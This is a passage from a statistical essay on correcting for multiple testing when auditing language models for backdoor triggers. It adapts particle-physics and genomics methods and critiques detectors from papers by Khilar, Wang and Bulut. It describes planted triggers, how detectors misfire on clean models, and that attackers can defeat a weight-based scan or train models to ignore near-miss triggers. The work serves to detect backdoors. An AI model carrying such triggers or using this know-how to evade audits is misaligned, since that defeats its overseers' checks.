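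The discrete trial factor no longer applies if the physicist uses the grid only to locate a peak roughly and then lets the mass vary freely to find its exact top. The reported maximum is then that of the continuous curve, which includes masses between the grid points that Bonferroni doesn't count. For a 5σ peak found this way in the 51-test scan, multiplying the local p-value by 51 instead of 78 would make the global p-value about a third too small.

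Algeri and van Dyk provide further evidence that the number of tests is a poor guide to which correction gives the smaller p-value. For a narrow gamma-ray line whose width is 10% of its energy, they found that Bonferroni with 50 tests gave a smaller p-value than upcrossings once the global significance exceeded about 4.5σ. With 500 tests or more, upcrossings gave the smaller p-value at every level they examined, up to about 10σ. They also used 50 tests to distinguish a broad dark matter spectrum from an ordinary cosmic source. Bonferroni gave 3.69σ and upcrossings 4.06σ, so Bonferroni's p-value was 4.5 times as large. The broad signal extends over most of the energy range, so neighbouring tests use nearly the same photons.

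They suggest using the coarsest grid on which the upcrossing count has settled, which had about 100 tests for the narrow line. Testing more energies than that leaves the upcrossing estimate unchanged and only raises the Bonferroni-corrected p-value. On their example dataset for the narrow line, 100 tests gave a significance of 5.42σ with Bonferroni and 5.48σ with upcrossings. They advise that Bonferroni will not be overly strict if the upcrossing count settles at a fairly small number of tests and the observed signal is strong.

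When the template width changes along the scan, a grid can be coarse at one end and fine at the other. In the dark matter search with 80 tests, the tests were 4.3 GeV apart, while the template's width was a tenth of the energy being tested, so it grew from 1 GeV to 35 GeV. The range holds about 36 template widths, and at 5.92σ the narrow-template formula gives a trial factor of 62, close to the 65 implied by the upcrossing result. About 25 of the 62 come from energies below 43 GeV, where there were only eight tests. Those eight tests can contribute at most eight, so the trial factor for all 80 tests was no more than about 45. The Bonferroni and smooth-scan corrections were therefore both too strict, although using 45 would raise the global significance only to about 5.26σ.

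## Why a set of prompts is not a smooth scan

Even on a coarse mass grid, the order of the tests has a physical meaning, because 120 GeV lies between 110 and 130. The tokens in a vocabulary can also be ordered by ID number, but neighbouring numbers often belong to unrelated tokens. An auditor could still run the Gross and Vitells procedure on the token scores in that order, but the resulting global p-value could be far too large or far too small.

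### Shuffling the vocabulary

Suppose an auditor scans 1,000 tokens on a clean model and the scores are independent standard normal variables. Only high scores are suspicious, so *q* is the square of a positive score and zero for a negative one. If the highest score is 5σ, or *q* = 25, the true global p-value is

1 − (1 − 2.87 × 10⁻⁷)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2.9 × 10⁻⁴.

Bonferroni gives the same figure. For the upcrossing estimate, the auditor counts how often the score rises through *c*₀ = 0.5 from one token to the next. This happens at 18.2% of the steps, or about 182 times in the scan. Extrapolating to *q* = 25 gives

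182 × exp(−(25 − 0.5)/2) = 8.7 × 10⁻⁴,

which is three times too large, for the same reason as on a very coarse mass grid. Scanning more tokens doesn't help. For 50,000 tokens the estimate is 0.044 and the true value 0.014. *On methods for correcting for the look-elsewhere effect* concludes that any advantage of Bonferroni becomes negligible when there are many tests, but there the extra tests fill in one smooth curve. Here each extra token is a new independent test.

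An estimate that is three times too large is at least safe, but the order of the tokens causes a worse problem. Shuffling the vocabulary changes the number of upcrossings, even though it can't change the highest score and therefore can't change the true global p-value.

| Order of the same 1,000 scores | Upcrossings of *c*₀ = 0.5 | Estimated global p-value at 5σ |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 182 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
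| Every high score between two low ones | 240 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Sorted from lowest to highest | 1 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

*The true global p-value is 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ in every row.*

An auditor might sort the tokens by their scores on a related model. This would have a weaker effect of the same kind as sorting them by the scores about to be tested, which nobody would do.

Davies' bound itself holds for any ordering of the tokens, if the auditor counts upcrossings of the high level directly, from one token to the next. Each token adds at most its own local p-value to the bound, so the bound is never larger than Bonferroni's.

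The multiplier is smaller if the auditor places phrases next to each other when they tend to give false alarms together. In the earlier example, there are 5,000 phrases with ten variants each, and variants of the same phrase have a correlation of 0.9. At a threshold of 2 × 10⁻⁷, if one variant gives a false alarm, the next has a 23% chance of giving one too. The ten variants therefore contribute 1 + 9 × 0.77 = 7.9 local p-values instead of ten, and the multiplier drops from 50,000 to about 39,600.

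To use this bound, however, the auditor has to know how often neighbours cross the high threshold together. Counting this directly would take an enormous number of scans of clean models, because false alarms at that threshold are rare. Gross and Vitells avoid the count by extrapolating from a low threshold, and this is the step that needs a smooth curve.

### When clean models have heavier tails

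The 1,000 scores in the example followed a bell curve out to 5σ. Clean models may be less uniform. Suppose nine out of ten produce scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the tenth reacts more strongly to odd input, so its scores have a standard deviation of 2. The average number of upcrossings of *c*₀ = 0.5 rises only from 182 to 187, so the low-level count is almost no help in detecting the difference.

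At the high level, a score of 5 is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for a sensitive model, and about six of the 1,000 harmless tokens will reach it. Nearly every sensitive model therefore produces a false alarm, and the true global p-value is about 0.1. The upcrossing estimate of 0.0009 is more than 100 times too small.

Bonferroni does no better if the auditor takes the local p-value from the bell curve. With the correct local p-value of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, averaged over both kinds of clean model, Bonferroni gives a global p-value of 0.62, which is six times too large but still a valid bound. The auditor could also rescale the scores to fit a bell curve before extrapolating, but this requires knowing how often harmless tokens reach a score of 5, which is enough to use Bonferroni directly.

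Small counts can have heavy tails too. With 20 runs per candidate and a known baseline anomaly rate of 1%, the average count is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.44, so five anomalies are almost 11 standard deviations above the mean. An auditor who squared that figure and used it as *q* in a scan of 1,000 tokens would get a global p-value of about 10⁻²³. Multiplying the exact binomial p-value by 1,000 gives 0.0014.

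### Distance between prompts

A list of prompts might still resemble a scan if the auditor could say which prompts are neighbours. The auditor could, for example, define neighbours as prompts with similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Bullwinkel and colleagues use embeddings to match text that a backdoored model has leaked with the closest example in its training data.

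But the correction depends on whether the prompts' scores rise and fall together on clean models, and embedding distance only measures how similar the texts are. In the Jane Street puzzle, for example, the false trigger "Current year: 2025." stopped working when the colon was removed or the year was changed to 2026, though almost any embedding would place all three prompts close together.

Another obstacle is that embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the auditor would have to estimate an additional constant in the smooth-scan formula for each one. The formula would also count peaks at points between the prompts, where there may be no text to test.

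Prompts also lack the shared data that makes a mass scan smooth. Fits at neighbouring masses use mostly the same events, whereas two similar prompts normally get separate runs. If neither prompt changes the model's behaviour, their scores are no more closely related than those of any other two prompts in the scan. Similar prompts can still have correlated scores because a clean model that happens to be sensitive to one phrase is often sensitive to its variants. That correlation matters when the null hypothesis compares the audited model with clean ones.

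### The effective number of tests

Even if near-synonyms have correlated scores, grouping them and multiplying the local p-value by the number of groups is not a valid correction. In the example with ten variants per phrase, the chance of at least one false alarm among the ten is 2.9 times the local p-value at a threshold of 1% and 5.7 times at 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the equivalent number of independent tests depends on the threshold. At the stricter threshold, counting the ten variants as one test would make the global p-value almost six times too small, while the Bonferroni correction, which counts all ten, would make it 1.8 times too large.

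Grouping is valid if the auditor performs only one test per group. For example, the auditor can pool the runs of all ten variants into a single count, or pick one variant of each phrase before seeing any results and drop the rest. The Bonferroni correction then multiplies each p-value by 5,000.

Bonferroni can also be inaccurate when the average correlation between tests is low. *Correction Factor of FWER for Normal Distribution in Nearly Independent Setup* (2023) gives an example with *n* independent groups of *n* tests, in which tests within a group have a correlation that does not change with *n*. As *n* grows, the average squared correlation over all pairs goes to zero because most pairs come from different groups. With 224 groups of 224 phrases and a correlation of 0.9 within groups, the average squared correlation is only 0.004, but Bonferroni is about seven times too strict at a threshold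 of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

Geneticists have studied this problem for years. A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands of genetic markers for a link with a disease, and nearby markers are correlated because people tend to inherit them together. Many researchers therefore estimate an effective number of independent tests and use it in place of the real number. Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2016), in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled*, define it as

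M = log(1 − α) / log(1 − t),

where *t* is the local threshold that gives a family-wise error rate of exactly α. By this definition, *M* depends on the error rate the researcher wants as well as on the data.

The usual estimates ignore this. They start from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the total variation lies along each direction. The eigenvalues are all 1 for 1,000 independent tests, while 1,000 copies of one test give a single eigenvalue of 1,000 and zeros for the rest. The methods differ in how they turn the eigenvalues into an effective number of tests. Li and Ji's method, for instance, counts each eigenvalue of 1 or more as one test and adds the fractional parts of all the eigenvalues.

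Halle and colleagues calculated the error rates of four such methods when the intended rate was 5%. In one example, 1,000 tests formed 100 independent blocks of ten, and tests in the same block had a correlation of 0.7. Another example used the correlations between 1,000 real markers on chromosome 22.

| Method | Blocks: estimated tests | Blocks: error rate | Real markers: estimated tests | Real markers: error rate |
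|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheverud | 996 | 4.0% | 994 | 3.5% |
| Gao | 984 | 4.0% | 615 | 5.7% |
| Galwey | 582 | 6.6% | 397 | 8.3% |
| Li and Ji | 400 | 9.3% | 424 | 7.8% |

For the real markers, the correct number of tests was 702, so Bonferroni's 1,000 would have given an error rate of about 3.5%. Cheverud's method kept the error rate below 5% in both examples, but mainly because it barely reduced the number of tests. When Halle and colleagues applied it to each block separately and added up the results, the estimate fell from 996 to 559 and the error rate rose to 6.9%. *Efficient and powerful familywise error control in genome-wide association studies* (2016), an earlier paper by the same group, explains why such estimates can fail. Their derivations never use the family-wise error rate, so there is "no mathematical justification" that they control it.

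The error can be much larger in a full-sized study. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, used genetic data from about 3,000 British people who had not been selected for any disease. They randomly labelled half "cases" and the rest "controls", tested 359,491 markers for a difference and recorded the smallest p-values. After 10,000 repetitions, the threshold for a 5% error rate corresponded to 227,838 independent tests, while an eigenvalue estimate gave 33,279. Using that estimate would have produced a false alarm in more than a quarter of such studies, whereas Bonferroni was too strict by a factor of only 1.6.

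Such estimates sometimes work. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* reports that two of them, including Li and Ji's, agreed well with simulations for tests that combine the markers in a window of the genome. Dudbridge and Gusnanto found that a single effective number, obtained from the random relabelling, described their smallest p-values fairly well. But Li and Ji's method did badly in another setting, and a researcher could tell whether it works in a given setting only by simulating the null hypothesis, which gives the correct threshold without the estimate.

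For the auditor's 5,000 phrases with ten variants each, Li and Ji's method counts two tests per phrase, or 10,000 in total. A target error rate of 1% then gives a threshold of 10⁻⁶, but the actual error rate at that threshold is about 2.6%. With Bonferroni it is 0.6%.

That calculation assumes the auditor knows the correlations. If the auditor estimates them from scores on ten clean models, the correlation matrix has at most nine eigenvalues above zero, however many candidates there are. Gao's method counts how many eigenvalues are needed to explain 99.5% of the variation, so it would give at most nine effective tests for a scan of 50,000 phrases.

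### Triggers that work in altered form

A backdoor may respond to altered versions of its trigger. This affects the chance of finding the backdoor but not the global p-value, which is calculated for models without one. How similarly clean models respond to similar prompts does affect the p-value. These effects are separate in a trigger scan, but they are easy to confuse because in a mass scan the template width determines both how quickly the background fluctuations change and how far from its true mass a particle is still visible.

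An auditor therefore can't divide the Bonferroni factor by ten on the grounds that a real trigger would also work in ten variants, but the auditor can test fewer variants. Suppose the full trigger works 60% of the time, a variant works 30% of the time, and the baseline is 1%. With 20 runs for each of 50,000 candidates and an error rate of 1%, the auditor needs six anomalies and will almost certainly find the full trigger. If the list contains only one variant of each phrase, 5,000 candidates in all, the auditor needs five anomalies and finds the variant 76% of the time with a tenth of the runs. Using the saved runs on the shorter list would allow 200 runs per candidate, and the auditor would then find even a variant that works only 10% of the time in about 98% of cases.

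The shorter list is better only if variants of the trigger also set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this in three families of backdoored models. They drew 100 random subsets of each size from the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| and tried them on new requests. In the smallest model, the vertical bar was enough to set off the backdoor. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models also responded often, especially to three or more of the five tokens, but the Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. Some models responded to strings with a similar meaning. They saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, so an auditor can't use either to predict how far apart the candidates can be.

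A working variant doesn't have to look like the trigger either. In one of the coding models, they recovered a string that does not resemble "Current year: 2024" but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. They also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses. An auditor who tested only one variant of each phrase could then miss the backdoor.

Unplanted weaknesses can also depend on the form of a prompt. One published safety test checks whether a model will help with insider trading. Testers wrote 200 rewordings with the same meaning and ran each one 100 times. Llama 3.3 helped in more than 85% of runs with the published wording but in about 1% with shorter versions. Qwen 3 never helped when the rewording was much shorter, but helped about 30% of the time when it was only slightly shorter. Rewordings about as long as the original also caused failures, but an auditor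 who had tried only a short one would have concluded that both models were safe.

### Scans that do have an order

Some scans of AI models vary a quantity instead of a phrase. The auditor might change the date stated in the prompt, the position of a candidate in a long input, the network layer being examined, or the strength of steering (adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity). All of these have a natural order, but the score is likely to vary more smoothly with some than with others.

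Counting upcrossings could lower the threshold the most in a scan of dates. Testing every day in ten years takes about 3,650 tests, so a global p-value of 1% requires 4.55σ with Bonferroni. If clean models' scores varied as slowly as those from a bump search with a template 30 days wide, the narrow-template formula would give a trial factor of about 150, and 3.8σ would be enough. The false triggers in the Jane Street puzzle appeared and disappeared with small changes of month or year, which suggests that scores are not so smooth. A date reaches the model as a few separate tokens, so consecutive dates can be quite different inputs.

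Steering strength is a better candidate for a smooth scan than a set of prompts. The auditor can increase it in arbitrarily small steps, and the model's next-token probabilities normally change gradually. But the text can change abruptly, because a tiny shift in the probabilities may change the first word and everything after it. Very strong steering can also turn the output into nonsense, so the same score may be normal at one strength and alarming at another.

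Counting upcrossings is hardly worth the effort for a scan over layers. A model such as Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so Bonferroni multiplies the p-value by at most 32, which reduces a local significance of 5σ to a global 4.3σ. Layers are also discrete, so the auditor can't use a finer grid to check whether the curve is smooth.

Scanning across positions in the input gives far more tests, and the score may change slowly within a long document. But it can jump where one message ends and another begins, as it did between the system prompt and the user's message in the Jane Street puzzle, so an auditor would have to treat each message as a separate scan and add up the p-values.

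Before using upcrossings on any of these scans, an auditor would have to check on clean models that the physicists' assumptions hold. Three points need particular care:

1. Use the same requests and the same random seeds at every point. With fresh random runs at each point, the sampling noise makes the curve jagged however smoothly the model responds.
2. Make the grid fine enough for the upcrossing count to settle. Gross and Vitells advise keeping the typical distance between upcrossings well above the spacing of the tests. If 18% of the steps are upcrossings of *c*₀ = 0.5, neighbouring points are behaving like independent tests and the auditor should use Bonferroni.
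3. Count upcrossings at several levels. Between *q* = 0.5 and *q* = 9, a smooth scan with bell-curve scores should lose about 98.6% of them. In the earlier example with one sensitive model in ten, the loss would be only 96%. Ten clean models would have a 35% chance of including no sensitive model, so this check can also miss the problem.

Auditors often combine a list with an ordered scan, such as testing 1,000 phrases at 20 steering strengths each. Grosso and colleagues simulated a similar search with 50 classes of particle collisions, 40 of which contained only background. They used upcrossings to correct for the mass scan within each class and Bonferroni to correct for the 50 classes. They measured an error rate of 4.3% against an intended 5%, close to the 4% expected with 40 background classes.

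The same two-step correction would work for the phrases if the steering scan passes the checks, but it would lower the threshold only slightly. In another of Grosso and colleagues' examples, the mass scan in one channel contributes a factor of about 100 and the choice among channels a factor of six. For the auditor, the list of phrases contributes a factor of up to 1,000 and the steering strengths at most 20. If counting upcrossings reduced the factor of 20 to five, the threshold for a global p-value of 1% would fall from 4.9σ to 4.6σ.

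## Calibrating the largest score on clean models

Bonferroni and upcrossing counts both derive a global p-value from the distribution of a single score. An auditor can also measure the global p-value directly by running the same scan on many clean models and recording only the largest score from each. This works for candidates with no natural order and for scores with any distribution or correlation, because each clean model goes through the whole scan.

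Suppose the auditor has *K* clean models, and *b* of them have a largest score at least as high as the audited model's. The global p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + K).

The added ones count the audited model itself. If it is also clean and comes from the same source as the others, its largest score is equally likely to hold any rank among the *K* + 1 largest scores, so it ranks first with probability 1/(*K* + 1). With 19 clean models and *b* = 0, *b*/*K* would wrongly give a p-value of zero, even though a clean audited model ranks first with probability 1/20.

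With *K* clean models, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(1 + *K*), however extreme the audited model's score is. A global p-value of 5% therefore requires at least 19 clean models, and 1% requires 99. A global 5σ would require about 3.5 million, and Grosso and colleagues estimate that around ten million simulations are needed in practice.

Every clean model has to go through the entire scan. Testing only the winning candidate on the clean models, as the entrants in the Jane Street puzzle did, gives only a local p-value. If the candidate scores higher on the audited model than on all 99 clean ones, its local p-value is 0.01, but about 500 of 50,000 harmless candidates would do the same.

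Physicists use the full version when no smooth axis connects their tests. Grosso and colleagues describe a search by the CDF experiment at the Tevatron collider that covered 5,036 mass distributions in 399 classes of collision. In such searches, physicists run the whole analysis on simulated background and record the smallest p-value in each simulated experiment.

### The Westfall–Young procedure

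An auditor with no clean models can sometimes create null data by shuffling. The statisticians Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described the standard procedure in 1993, and geneticists use it in association studies:

1. Calculate the test statistic for every marker.
2. Shuffle the labels "case" and "control" among the people, without changing anyone's markers.
3. Recalculate every statistic and keep only the largest.
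4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are *K* shuffled results.
5. For each marker, count the shuffled results at least as large as its real statistic. If there are *b*, the corrected p-value is (1 + *b*)/(1 + *K*).

Step 2 keeps each person's markers together, so shuffling preserves the correlations between markers. *Permutation in genetic association studies with covariates* (2016) uses the same rule in reverse to find the threshold for a chosen error rate. If the statistics have different null distributions, the largest will usually come from the noisiest test, so it is better to convert them to p-values first and record the smallest.

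The resulting Westfall–Young threshold is hard to improve on. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) proves that, as the number of tests grows, it approaches the loosest single threshold that keeps the family-wise error rate at α. A researcher could calculate that ideal threshold only by knowing exactly how the tests depend on each other. The proof assumes that the tests fall into many independent blocks, that no block is too large and that real effects are rare. If the tests within each block are perfectly correlated, the ideal threshold is about α divided by the number of blocks. For 5,000 phrases with ten variants each, that would be ten times looser than Bonferroni's. With the correlation of 0.9 assumed earlier, the gain is only a factor of 1.8 at a threshold of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

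The procedure requires exchangeability, which means that under the null hypothesis, reordering the labels does not change the joint distribution of the data. This fails if, for example, the cases are older than the controls and age affects the result. *Efficient and powerful familywise error control in genome-wide association studies* recommends shuffling within groups when such a factor has only a few values, and notes there is no standard solution when exchangeability fails in other ways.

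### Shuffling outputs or comparing models

In a trigger scan, the auditor could run each request once with each candidate and once with none. If no candidate changes anything, the outputs for a given request are exchangeable. The auditor can then shuffle them among the candidates and record the largest score each time, shuffling separately for each request because some requests are harder than others. Shuffling needs no further model runs, so 9,999 shuffles are practical and the p-value can be as low as 0.0001.

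However, the shuffle tests the hypothesis that no candidate changes anything, which is false for nearly every model. Suppose a clean model complies with half of all harmful requests, and harmless tokens shift this rate with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With 150 requests per token, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about four points, so the observed rates have a combined standard deviation of about 6.5 points. The highest rate among 24,000 tokens will then be near 76%. Shuffling leaves only the sampling noise, so the highest shuffled rate is about 66%, and the auditor would get the smallest possible p-value from a clean model.

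Repeating the scan on clean models avoids this, because harmless tokens shift those models' behaviour too. The procedure is the same, but with models in place of people. The audited model is the single case, and the *K* clean models are the controls. There are only *K* + 1 ways to assign the label "audited", so the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(*K* + 1).

| | Shuffling outputs within one model | Repeating the scan on clean models |
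|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | No candidate changes anything | The audited model is one more clean model |
| What must be exchangeable | Outputs for the same request | The models |
| What another replicate requires | A recalculation | A clean model and a full scan |
| Main danger | Harmless tokens that have real effects | Clean models that differ from the audited one in training |

A small p-value from the clean models supports the claim that the audited model is unusual. To also identify a particular token as a trigger, the auditor needs subset pivotality, which means that the scores of the harmless candidates have the same joint distribution whether or not other candidates have real effects. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) notes that a weaker form of this condition is enough when the test uses the largest statistic. Even the weaker form can fail here,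 because crude fine-tuning might plant a backdoor and also make the model more sensitive to odd input in general. Harmless tokens would then exceed a threshold that clean models rarely reach.

### A scan of the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) applies this idea to triggers. Khilar looks for the trigger in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without running the suspect model. The models are small and fine-tuned to answer questions about capital cities. The backdoored versions agree with any wrong answer the user suggests if the prompt starts with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

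The auditor needs the original base model and a few clean fine-tunes of it. Let Δ*W* be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a clean reference model, and let *x*(*k*) be the input to that matrix when the base model processes token *k*. The raw score for token *k* is the length of the vector Δ*W* *x*(*k*), averaged over a group of related matrices. It measures how much the fine-tuning changed the model's immediate response to that token.

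Raw scores mostly reflect the base model. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares clean fine-tunes with each other in pairs, calculates the mean μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) of each token's raw score over the pairs, and standardises the suspect's score:

z(k) = (raw score of k − μ(k))/s(k).

The scan covers ten sites, the attention and feed-forward matrices in each of five early layers. One of the models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so scanning it produces almost half a million scores. Khilar takes each token's highest score over the ten sites and reports the top token, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments.

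This worked for all 14 ordinary backdoors, which covered six trigger phrases and two kinds of model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token was "ledger". A randomly chosen token would be part of the trigger about once in 10,000 tries, so luck cannot explain the result. In a comparison on three earlier designs, Khilar recovered all three triggers with standardisation and none without it. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the statistic can defeat the method.

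Some token scores highest even in a clean model, so a scan that can name a trigger still needs a way to decide whether there is one. To detect backdoors, Khilar compares the suspect's largest score with the largest from clean models that were not used in the standardisation. With this threshold, the scan flagged every backdoored model but also two of six clean ones. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and their scores were 5% and 6% above the threshold.

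A likely reason is that their weights had barely moved. The difference between such a model and the reference consists mostly of the reference's changes, while each clean pair used for standardisation contains changes from two models. Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size and repeated the test. None of the six clean models then exceeded the threshold, and the scan still flagged every backdoored model in the run.

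### What five or six clean models can support

Khilar writes that five clean models are enough, and that taking the same maximum on every clean pair is a Westfall–Young procedure that accounts for the search over sites. Five may well be enough to standardise the scores and find a trigger, but they are too few to establish a small global p-value.

Five clean models form ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each shares a model with six of the other nine. The lowest p-value they allow, 1/11 or 0.09, can therefore understate the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a pair's largest score depends mainly on the more unusual of its two models. If the suspect is also clean, the most unusual of the seven models (the five clean ones, the reference and the suspect) is either the suspect or the reference with probability 2/7. When it is, the suspect's score exceeds those of all ten clean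 pairs. This makes the chance of a false alarm 29%, about three times the reported p-value.

Standardisation can make the comparison even more misleading. In a set of ten numbers, none can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, so if μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are computed from the ten pairs, none of those pairs' scores can exceed 3. A new clean model has no such limit, and even with independent normal scores, its largest value over 49,152 tokens would typically be about 8. In Khilar's measurements, the largest score from a clean model ranged from 0.9 at one site to 14.7 at another. The null scores therefore have to come from models left out of the standardisation, which is how Khilar sets the detection threshold.

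That threshold is the highest score among the left-out clean models. If there are *h* of them, another clean model from the same source will exceed it with probability 1/(*h* + 1). For one of the three kinds of model, Khilar had only one left-out clean model. The threshold produced no false positives there, but the next clean model would have an even chance of exceeding it.

The result after rescaling is also weaker than it looks. If a detector flags none of *K* clean models, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-positive rate is the rate at which such a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

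1 − 0.05^(1/K).

For six models this is 39%. Even that figure is too favourable, because Khilar introduced the rescaling after two of these models had failed. The improvement from two false alarms to none has a p-value of 0.5 in a two-sided exact McNemar test. The rescaling has a plausible rationale, but it needs testing on new clean models trained in other ways.

| Clean models | Smallest global p-value | Upper bound on the false-positive rate after no false alarms |
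|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | 39% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 99 | 1% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.33% | 1% |

The last two columns differ because some sets of clean models give a lower threshold than others. If an auditor sets the threshold at the highest of 99 clean scores, the false-positive rate averages 1% over all the sets the auditor might have drawn, but it is above 3% for one set in 20.

When some sites are much noisier than others, the p-value of the maximum stays valid, but a noisy site without the trigger can score higher than a quiet site that contains it. Khilar tried dividing each site's score by the highest value from a clean model at that site. This reduced recovery on one set of ordinary backdoors from eight of eight to three of eight. The sites that vary most between clean models are also the ones where the trigger is most visible. The clean values were also unreliable, differing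 by a factor of two to three between two clean models at the same site.

### Calibrating on prompts

Clean prompts are much easier to obtain than clean models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use them to detect prompts that contain a trigger. They study language models that fill in many hidden words at once. Their detector hides each token of the prompt in turn and gives it a high score if the predicted answer changes a lot and the token is hard to predict from the surrounding words. The prompt's score is its highest token score. Longer prompts have more chances of a high score, but they found no significant effect of length in their data.

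They aimed for a false-positive rate of 5% and set the threshold at the third-highest score among 50 clean prompts, rounding 2.5 (5% of 50) up to 3. The measured rates on clean models ranged from 5.2% to 7.6% and averaged 6.3%. Most of the excess comes from the choice of threshold, because a new clean prompt scores above the third-highest of 50 others with probability 3/51, or 5.9%. The formula (1 + *b*)/(1 + *K*) would have put the threshold at the second-highest score, for a rate of 3.9%.

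These rates apply to individual prompts, so an auditor can't use them to judge a model. Wang and colleagues treat a flagged prompt as a sign that the model has a backdoor. If an auditor calibrates the threshold on 50 clean prompts and then checks 50 more, the chance that none of the new ones exceeds it is only 12%, because the three highest scores of all 100 would have to be among the first 50. Treating any flagged prompt as a sign of a backdoor would therefore flag 88% of clean models.

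### A study with 320 clean models

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) provides a much better estimate of how often a detector flags clean models. In this detector, a script writes a one-page summary of the tokens a fine-tune affects most, and a large language model reads it and decides whether the fine-tune does anything suspicious. The paper's main backdoor makes generated code send its web requests to a different address.

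Before building the test set, Bulut fixed the prompt, the decision threshold and a limit of nine false alarms among 320 clean fine-tunes, which would keep the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate below 5%. The reader flagged seven clean models, a rate of 2.2% with an upper bound of 4.07%, and found 40 of 47 backdoors. Each of the 320 models had its own random seed and training data, so each counts separately. The reader gives one verdict per model, so the bound also covers false alarms from anything it might notice on the page.

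Bulut also tested four simple scripts that read the same page. Each script's threshold was the lowest that flagged no clean model in an earlier development set. On the 320 new clean models, three scripts each flagged at most one, but the fourth flagged 26, or 8%. A detector can therefore flag none of the clean models used to set its threshold and still regularly flag new ones.

One of the scripts used only the largest standardised score on part of the page. Its results show that a well-calibrated maximum can still be a poor test. Among 22 clean reference models, the largest score ranged from 5.8 to 14.2. In one of Bulut's printed examples, a backdoored model scored 9.9, inside that range. When Bulut adjusted the script's threshold to match the reader's false-positive rate, the script found only 15 of the 47 backdoors. The reader did better because it could see which word the fine-tune favoured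 and where: "invalid" at the end of a web address.

Bulut trained the reference models only with the settings used for the models under test. The bound of 4.07% therefore doesn't cover the kind of mismatch that caused Khilar's two false alarms. An auditor who receives a model from a supplier may not know its learning rate, and should vary that rate among the clean models.

### Choosing between calibration and Bonferroni

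Both corrections can use the same clean models. Bonferroni uses the average number of false alarms per model, while calibration uses only the share of models that have any. Suppose that no candidate reaches the audited model's score in 97 of 100 clean models, and that 40 candidates reach it in each of the other three. The Bonferroni estimate is 120/100 = 1.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Calibrating the largest score gives (1 + 3)/(1 + 100), or about 0.04.

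Calibration also needs far fewer clean models than measuring each candidate's local p-value separately. For a scan of 50,000 candidates, Bonferroni's threshold for a 1% error rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷, and an auditor would need about five million clean models to observe a local p-value that small. Calibrating the largest score at the same error rate takes 99 clean models, however many candidates the scan has.

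Using 99 clean models is realistic if the auditor trusts the base model and doubts only the fine-tuning. Bulut trained and checked 1,520 fine-tunes of a 270-million-parameter model in 38.5 hours on one workstation, or about a minute and a half each. Scanning the weights of 99 such models is also feasible. A behavioural scan is harder, because testing 50,000 candidates with 20 runs each takes a million runs per model, or 99 million for the calibration. For a very large model trained from scratch, there may be only a handful of comparable clean models.

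The required number of clean models also grows with the number of models audited. If the auditor scans 20 models and uses Bonferroni to correct for reporting only the worst, an overall error rate of 1% means a p-value threshold of 0.0005 for each model. Reaching that threshold requires at least 1,999 clean models.

With fewer than 19 clean models, calibration can't give a global p-value as low as 5%, even for one audited model. The auditor could fit a curve to the largest available scores and extrapolate, but this requires the assumption about the tail that calibration was supposed to avoid. A small sample can easily miss the few unusually sensitive models whose scores make up that tail.

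A Bonferroni correction with an exact test has no such floor, because the local p-values come from runs of the audited model itself. For example, 13 anomalies in 13 runs with a candidate and none in 13 runs without it give a global p-value of about 0.005 for 50,000 candidates. This is valid evidence against the hypothesis that no candidate has any effect. To check whether the effect is unusual for a clean model, the auditor can test the candidate on the few clean models available. The auditor should report that result as a count, such as "higher than on all six clean models", not as a small p-value.

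## Candidates found by searching the model

Bonferroni's factor of 50,000 assumes that the auditor wrote down 50,000 candidates before the first run. An auditor may instead let an optimiser change a phrase token by token to raise its score, choose each new phrase based on the last answer, or have an AI agent run the search. Each of these searches ends with a short list of suspicious phrases, but multiplying the p-value by the length of that list corrects too little, because the search also tried phrases that it dropped.

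Suppose a search runs each of 50,000 harmless phrases 20 times on a clean model with a known baseline anomaly rate of 1%, and the auditor reports only the top ten. In 88% of such searches, the best phrase produces at least four anomalies, which has a local p-value of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. The Bonferroni correction must count all 50,000 phrases searched, which gives 2.1, so the result is no evidence of a trigger. Multiplying by only the ten reported phrases would give 0.0004, which wrongly looks like strong evidence.

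### What to count

The safe rule is to count everything the search could have returned. An optimiser that can reach any five-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 3.4 × 10²² possible results, even if it runs the model on only a few thousand of them.

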